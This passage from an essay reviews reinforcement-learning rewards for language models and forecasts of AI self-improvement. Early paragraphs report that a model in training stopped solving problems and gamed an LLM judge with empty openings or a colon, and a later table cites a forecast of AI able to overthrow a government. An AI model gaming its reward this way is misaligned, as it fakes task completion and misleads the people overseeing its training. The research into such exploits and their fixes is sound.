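where $d$ measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the judge. Quality rises at first, peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and by this formula is back where it started at twice that distance. The judge's own score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who looked only at that score wouldn't know when to stop. Larger judges allowed more improvement before the peak. DeepSeek ran into the same problem with R1's preference rewards.

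Some exploits are very crude. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that model judges often accepted a reply that was only a colon or an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", even though the judges had the correct answer to compare it with. The researchers noticed the flaw when a model in training stopped solving problems and produced only such openings. They largely fixed it by training a judge on examples of empty replies, but this protects only against tricks that someone has already found, like the defences against ring attacks in Go.

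Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, avoid judging the answer at all. Their program sorts the steps of a model's reasoning into groups of similar steps and links two groups whenever one follows directly after the other. The reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}C+\frac{1}{1+L}$$

where $C$ measures how often groups linked to the same group are also linked to each other, and $L$ is the average number of links between two groups. Three groups that all link to each other earn the maximum of 1, while four in a simple chain earn 0.375. The reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

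On four mathematics tests, this method raised the average score of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters from 64.5 to 72.2, slightly more than rewarding correct answers did (71.7). Two other methods that used no answer key also scored above 71. Because such different rewards led to almost the same score, they probably brought out an ability the model already had, as random rewards did for an earlier Qwen model. The paper also reports gains of 30% to 35% on WildBench, a set of open-ended requests from users. A model judged the responses, so the gains could partly reflect a style that model judges rate highly.

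Pronesti and colleagues limit the damage a judge can do by letting it decide only between answers that an answer key can't separate. Their method ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one and uses the judge's score to order the answers within each group. With $G$ answers, the one ranked $\rho$ gets an advantage of

$$A = 2-(\rho-1)\frac{4}{G-1}$$

Suppose three of six answers are correct and the answer the judge scores highest is wrong. If the judge's score alone set the ranking, that answer would get the largest possible push, +2. Under the combined ranking, it comes fourth and gets −0.4, so training makes it less likely.

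On medical multiple-choice tests, the combined method averaged 65.2%, compared with 62.7% for training on checked answers alone and 60.0% before training. The model trained only on the judge's scores and a reward for correct formatting gave replies that the researchers could not score. In this experiment, the judge's scores helped when added to a verifier but could not replace it.

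## Forecasts that rest on the three arguments

On 22 November, two days after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence, usually defined as AI that surpasses people in every field, was arriving soon. Wang also thinks that how people respond in the next year will matter greatly (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Yann LeCun, a former colleague at Meta, wasn't convinced, and joked that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*).

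The proof doesn't settle this argument, because Lean could check the proof and most work has no such check. Predicting general superhuman ability from results in games and mathematics requires a further assumption, and forecasters have made different ones.

### Learning from the results of actions

Silver and Sutton start from a trade-off. Self-play made programs superhuman, but only at problems with a single, precisely defined reward. Training on human text gave models a wide range of skills, but they lost the ability to discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect to get both from agents that act in the world for months or years:

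1. People who judge an agent's plans in advance will reject good ideas that they don't appreciate.
2. The world offers other signals, such as heart rates, exam results, sales and energy use.
3. A neural network can combine these signals into a reward that suits a user's goal, and adjust the mix if the user is unhappy.
4. An agent that learns from such rewards can discover things that people don't know.

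Silver and Sutton point out that an AI trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI has to do the same.

The third step is the most doubtful, because a signal that is easy to measure usually captures only part of a goal. An agent rewarded for a student's Spanish exam results might teach exam tricks when the student wants to talk to their in-laws. The student can complain, but then the reward depends on human judgement again. That judgement is at least better than before, because someone who has experienced the result knows more about it than an expert who has only seen the plan.

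Gaining experience also takes time. Silver and Sutton concede that a new drug will still need trials in the real world, and they think such delays may limit how fast AI can improve itself. In some kinds of work, testing on many people at once can make up for this. A fitness app with a million users could try a thousand kinds of advice on a thousand people each and have results within months. A government with one health service can't do that, so the argument is much weaker for one-off decisions.

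### From mathematics to AI research

Yudkowsky, as quoted by Mowshowitz, makes a narrower claim. He thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing that it has made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The uranium isn't yet good enough for a bomb, but the same process might soon produce some that is.

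The claim is most convincing where tests are also fast and cheap, which drug trials, for example, are not.

It also assumes that the methods would work without Alpöge. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that a truly general AI wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide it. Marcus also calls the proof inelegant because it is 250,000 pages long, but that figure turned out to be a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge admitted the draft has about 60,000 pages. Marcus's point about guidance is stronger, but it doesn't apply to most of OpenAI's October results, which came from a single prompt.

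A week before the proof, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, made the most detailed case that AI research will go the way of mathematics. Together with a later discussion of objections, the argument has five steps:

1. AI went from struggling with school contests in 2024 to solving famous open problems in 2026, because proofs are easy to check.
2. AI research has quick numerical tests too, such as how well a new model predicts text it hasn't seen.
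3. AI will therefore match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.
4. It will then fit as much progress into one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, which took about six.
5. The improvements will be general, so by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best experts in every field.

Patel also cites signs that AI is already speeding up research. Over the summer of 2026, coding agent use among the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers rose from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude led over 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures measure how much work the companies hand to AI, but not how much faster they make discoveries.

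The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours without being able to do either. He also thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, because an AI company mostly wants a method that works, whereas mathematicians want to understand why something is true.

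The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all language models, two years earlier, since its main ingredient was already known. If so, an AI good at connecting known ideas might have saved those two years. But the right combination is easy to see in hindsight, and the example leaves out other combinations that looked just as promising in 2015.

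### Objections that Patel answers

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader named Jim objects that people who use AI at work every day don't see anything like this. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit Patel's videos. The argument requires AI to excel only at AI research, which would then make it better at everything else.

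Cindy Wu raises a more serious objection. Before AI can improve a score, someone has to define one that measures the right thing and is hard to cheat, and Wu thinks this is most of the work. Patel answers that several good measures exist. Researchers could measure how well a model predicts unseen text, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open problems it solves, or whether it could derive general relativity from texts up to 1700, a harder version of Hassabis's test. Patel adds that improvements found on narrow tasks have often worked more generally. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it also worked for images.

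Each of these measures captures only part of what people want from AI. The small models that Shlegeris and colleagues tested were already superhuman at predicting text but far worse than people at writing code. A company could make cheating harder by using many measures together, but someone would still have to decide what to do when the measures disagree.

Wu also pointed out that progress depends on data, which somebody has to create. To find out how much, Patel paid for a study by Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. But the data improved mostly through better filtering and the generation of artificial text, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other fields. This is a good answer to Wu's point for the first stage of training, but the study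 used public text collections, so it doesn't show how much models gain later from tasks that lawyers or bankers write for them.

The third step is still the one with the most evidence against it. In the tests described in the previous section, agents did the engineering well but were poor at inventing methods, at abandoning a failing approach and at choosing between proposals. Mathematicians have a similar experience. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) estimates that AI makes them about 50% more productive, even though it often does in minutes what used to take hours. By Amdahl's law, AI would produce that gain if it did a third of the work instantly and didn't speed up the rest.

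### Whether a shortage of data would stop it

If AI research were automated, AI could improve itself in ever faster rounds, which forecasters call an intelligence explosion. A common objection is that models need enormous numbers of examples, and collecting them for every job would take years. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that AI would first invent a way to learn from as few examples as people do. The same method could then work for many jobs, just as AlphaZero's learning method mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is bad at Go.

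AlphaZero learned from games with clear results, which most jobs don't provide. People can still learn to manage a team from a few years of confusing feedback, so an AI system that learned as efficiently as they do could learn this too. The lack of clear results would then matter much less. Copies of such a system could work in a thousand companies and share what they learned, which would be a new form of aggregated knowledge. But AI would have to invent this more efficient learning method while it still learned inefficiently.

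Forethought accepts that data would slow things down in two ways. Above the level of the best experts, AI would have to create better examples from scratch. And while today's models learned about the transformer from millions of articles and programs, a technique that AI invented last week would have no such literature. Forethought argues that these handicaps would be about the same at every step, so progress would still accelerate. In this invented example, each step would otherwise take half as long as the one before:

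| Months needed for | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 33.75 |
| Handicap doubles at each step | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 72 |

The second row shows Forethought's expectation, a delay of about a year. In the third row, the first step takes 1.5 times as long as it otherwise would, the second 3 times, and so on, and progress doesn't accelerate at all. The conclusion therefore depends on the handicap staying constant. The part due to missing literature may stay constant, since every new technique starts with no literature. This is less obvious for the part due to the quality of examples, because it may become harder to create examples a system can learn from as the system improves.

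Forethought also concedes that a lack of data could plausibly delay the automation of AI research, partly because few records show good judgement about research. Patel expects this automation within a couple of years. Forethought adds that a shortage of computing power could very plausibly prevent the explosion. Let $r$ be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates by itself only if $r>1$. If new methods come half as fast when companies can't keep increasing the computing power used in training, an $r$ of 1.4 falls to 0.7, and each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last.

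### Later dates and other routes

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the same step. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil says the main disagreement is about whether better AI could keep speeding up research with a fixed amount of computing power and real-world data. An explosion would require this to continue until efficiency had improved many times over, enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it would. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not, and expects AI's weaknesses, such as needing so many examples, to disappear quickly once research is automated.

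Christiano's forecast is the most urgent. He thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to compete with or control (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If he is right, AI could be dangerous without matching the best people at every kind of open-ended work.

| Forecaster | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Christiano | 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year, unless development slows |
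| Kokotajlo | Over 50% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Erdil | 10–20% chance of such an explosion within three years, and full automation around 2040 (median) |

Other people expect AI's mathematical ability to stay well ahead of its other abilities. Kai Williams suggested in the newsletter Understanding AI in November 2026 that mathematical skill may not carry over to other work. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* had described a possible future in which, for several years around 2030, AI is vastly better than people at mathematics but still worse at most office jobs, and the world economy grows by less than 10% a year. Varoquaux gives the usual reason, that progress in both Go and mathematics depends on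 how easy it is to tell whether you have succeeded.

This is close to the situation in late 2026, but Patel also expects AI to be uneven until it has automated AI research, so the situation fits both views. The two views differ on whether AI research is more like mathematics or office work.

LeCun objects to language models themselves. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and left Meta after 12 years to start a company called AMI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that language models handle sequences of symbols well and can pass exams, but won't lead to real intelligence. He argues that a small child learns more about the world by watching it than a chatbot learns from all the text online. AMI is therefore building world models, systems meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does.

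The Riemann proof is weak evidence against LeCun, because mathematics consists of symbols, which he says language models handle well. The sharp rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is harder to reconcile with his view, because the index includes animation and architecture projects. His joke about driving exaggerates, since driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, although they need far more practice than a teenager does. LeCun's position doesn't imply that human ability is a limit for AI. Like LeCun, Silver and Sutton want agents to have world models, so that they can predict the results of their actions.

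### The record of forecasts about mathematics

Forecasters have mostly expected mathematical milestones much later than they happened:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | By early 2022 | 8% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 |
| Yudkowsky | By early 2022 | At least 16% | Same |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | Same |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | 8.6% | Same |
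| Metaculus | July 2026 | Riemann hypothesis proved in the 2040s | Proved in November 2026 |
| Metaculus | Just before the proof | Around 2035 | Same |

The superforecasters and experts were taking part in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament. Mowshowitz warns that many people on Metaculus rarely update their forecasts, so in November they probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026. Claude did no better when someone asked it how likely such an effort was to succeed within 40 days. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

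Individual mathematicians were also surprised. Willison (2025) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who wrote just after the olympiad gold medals that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. The proof came 16 months later. Litt had good reason for doubt, since olympiad contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem and serious research takes months or years. He also said that some of the obstacles might soon be overcome. By 19 November 2026, Aaronson was more cautious. He recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) that someone at dinner asked him whether a proof was still several years away, that he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and that he read about the proof the next morning.

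Tao's record is better. In 2023 he predicted that by 2026 AI, used properly, would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. Alpöge's work with Claude went at least that far. In a March 2026 interview with Patel, Tao said he expected teams of people and AI to dominate mathematics for much longer. The Riemann proof fits that forecast, but OpenAI's single-prompt results suggest that AI may need people less than he thought.

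One surprising event can't refute a forecast of 8%, because about one in twelve events given that probability should happen, but it can help to compare forecasters. Yudkowsky gave olympiad gold at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so by Bayes' rule someone who had trusted them equally should afterwards have favoured Yudkowsky's view of AI progress by at least two to one. The superforecasters did worst, since the experts gave the outcome almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

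The six misses in the table are also closer to one large surprise than to six independent ones. They probably all happened because AI improved much faster than expected at problems whose answers a computer or an expert can check.

Outside mathematics, some famous forecasts expected progress too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them. The same year, Elon Musk predicted that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and it didn't. So the errors about mathematics don't justify making every AI forecast ten years earlier.

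People can also overcorrect. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. In the days after the Riemann proof, the probability on a real-money market that someone would settle it before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

Litt's list of obstacles included the difficulty of keeping track of long arguments, planning far ahead and staying consistent, as well as unclear rewards and a lack of training data. Litt thought that many of these also prevent AI from doing other jobs. For the Riemann proof, Claude produced a consistent argument tens of thousands of pages long with Alpöge's guidance, so a forecaster who expected AI to lose its way in long projects should now be less confident of that. But Lean made the reward perfectly clear, so the proof is weak evidence of how AI will do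 in open-ended work when nobody can say what counts as success.

Erdil's predictions for 2027 would test some of what the mathematical results leave out. Patel reports that Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Games have clear results, so success at them would be further evidence about work that is easy to check. Folding laundry would be better evidence against LeCun's view if a language model controlled the robot. Neither would show whether AI can choose a good research question or run a company.
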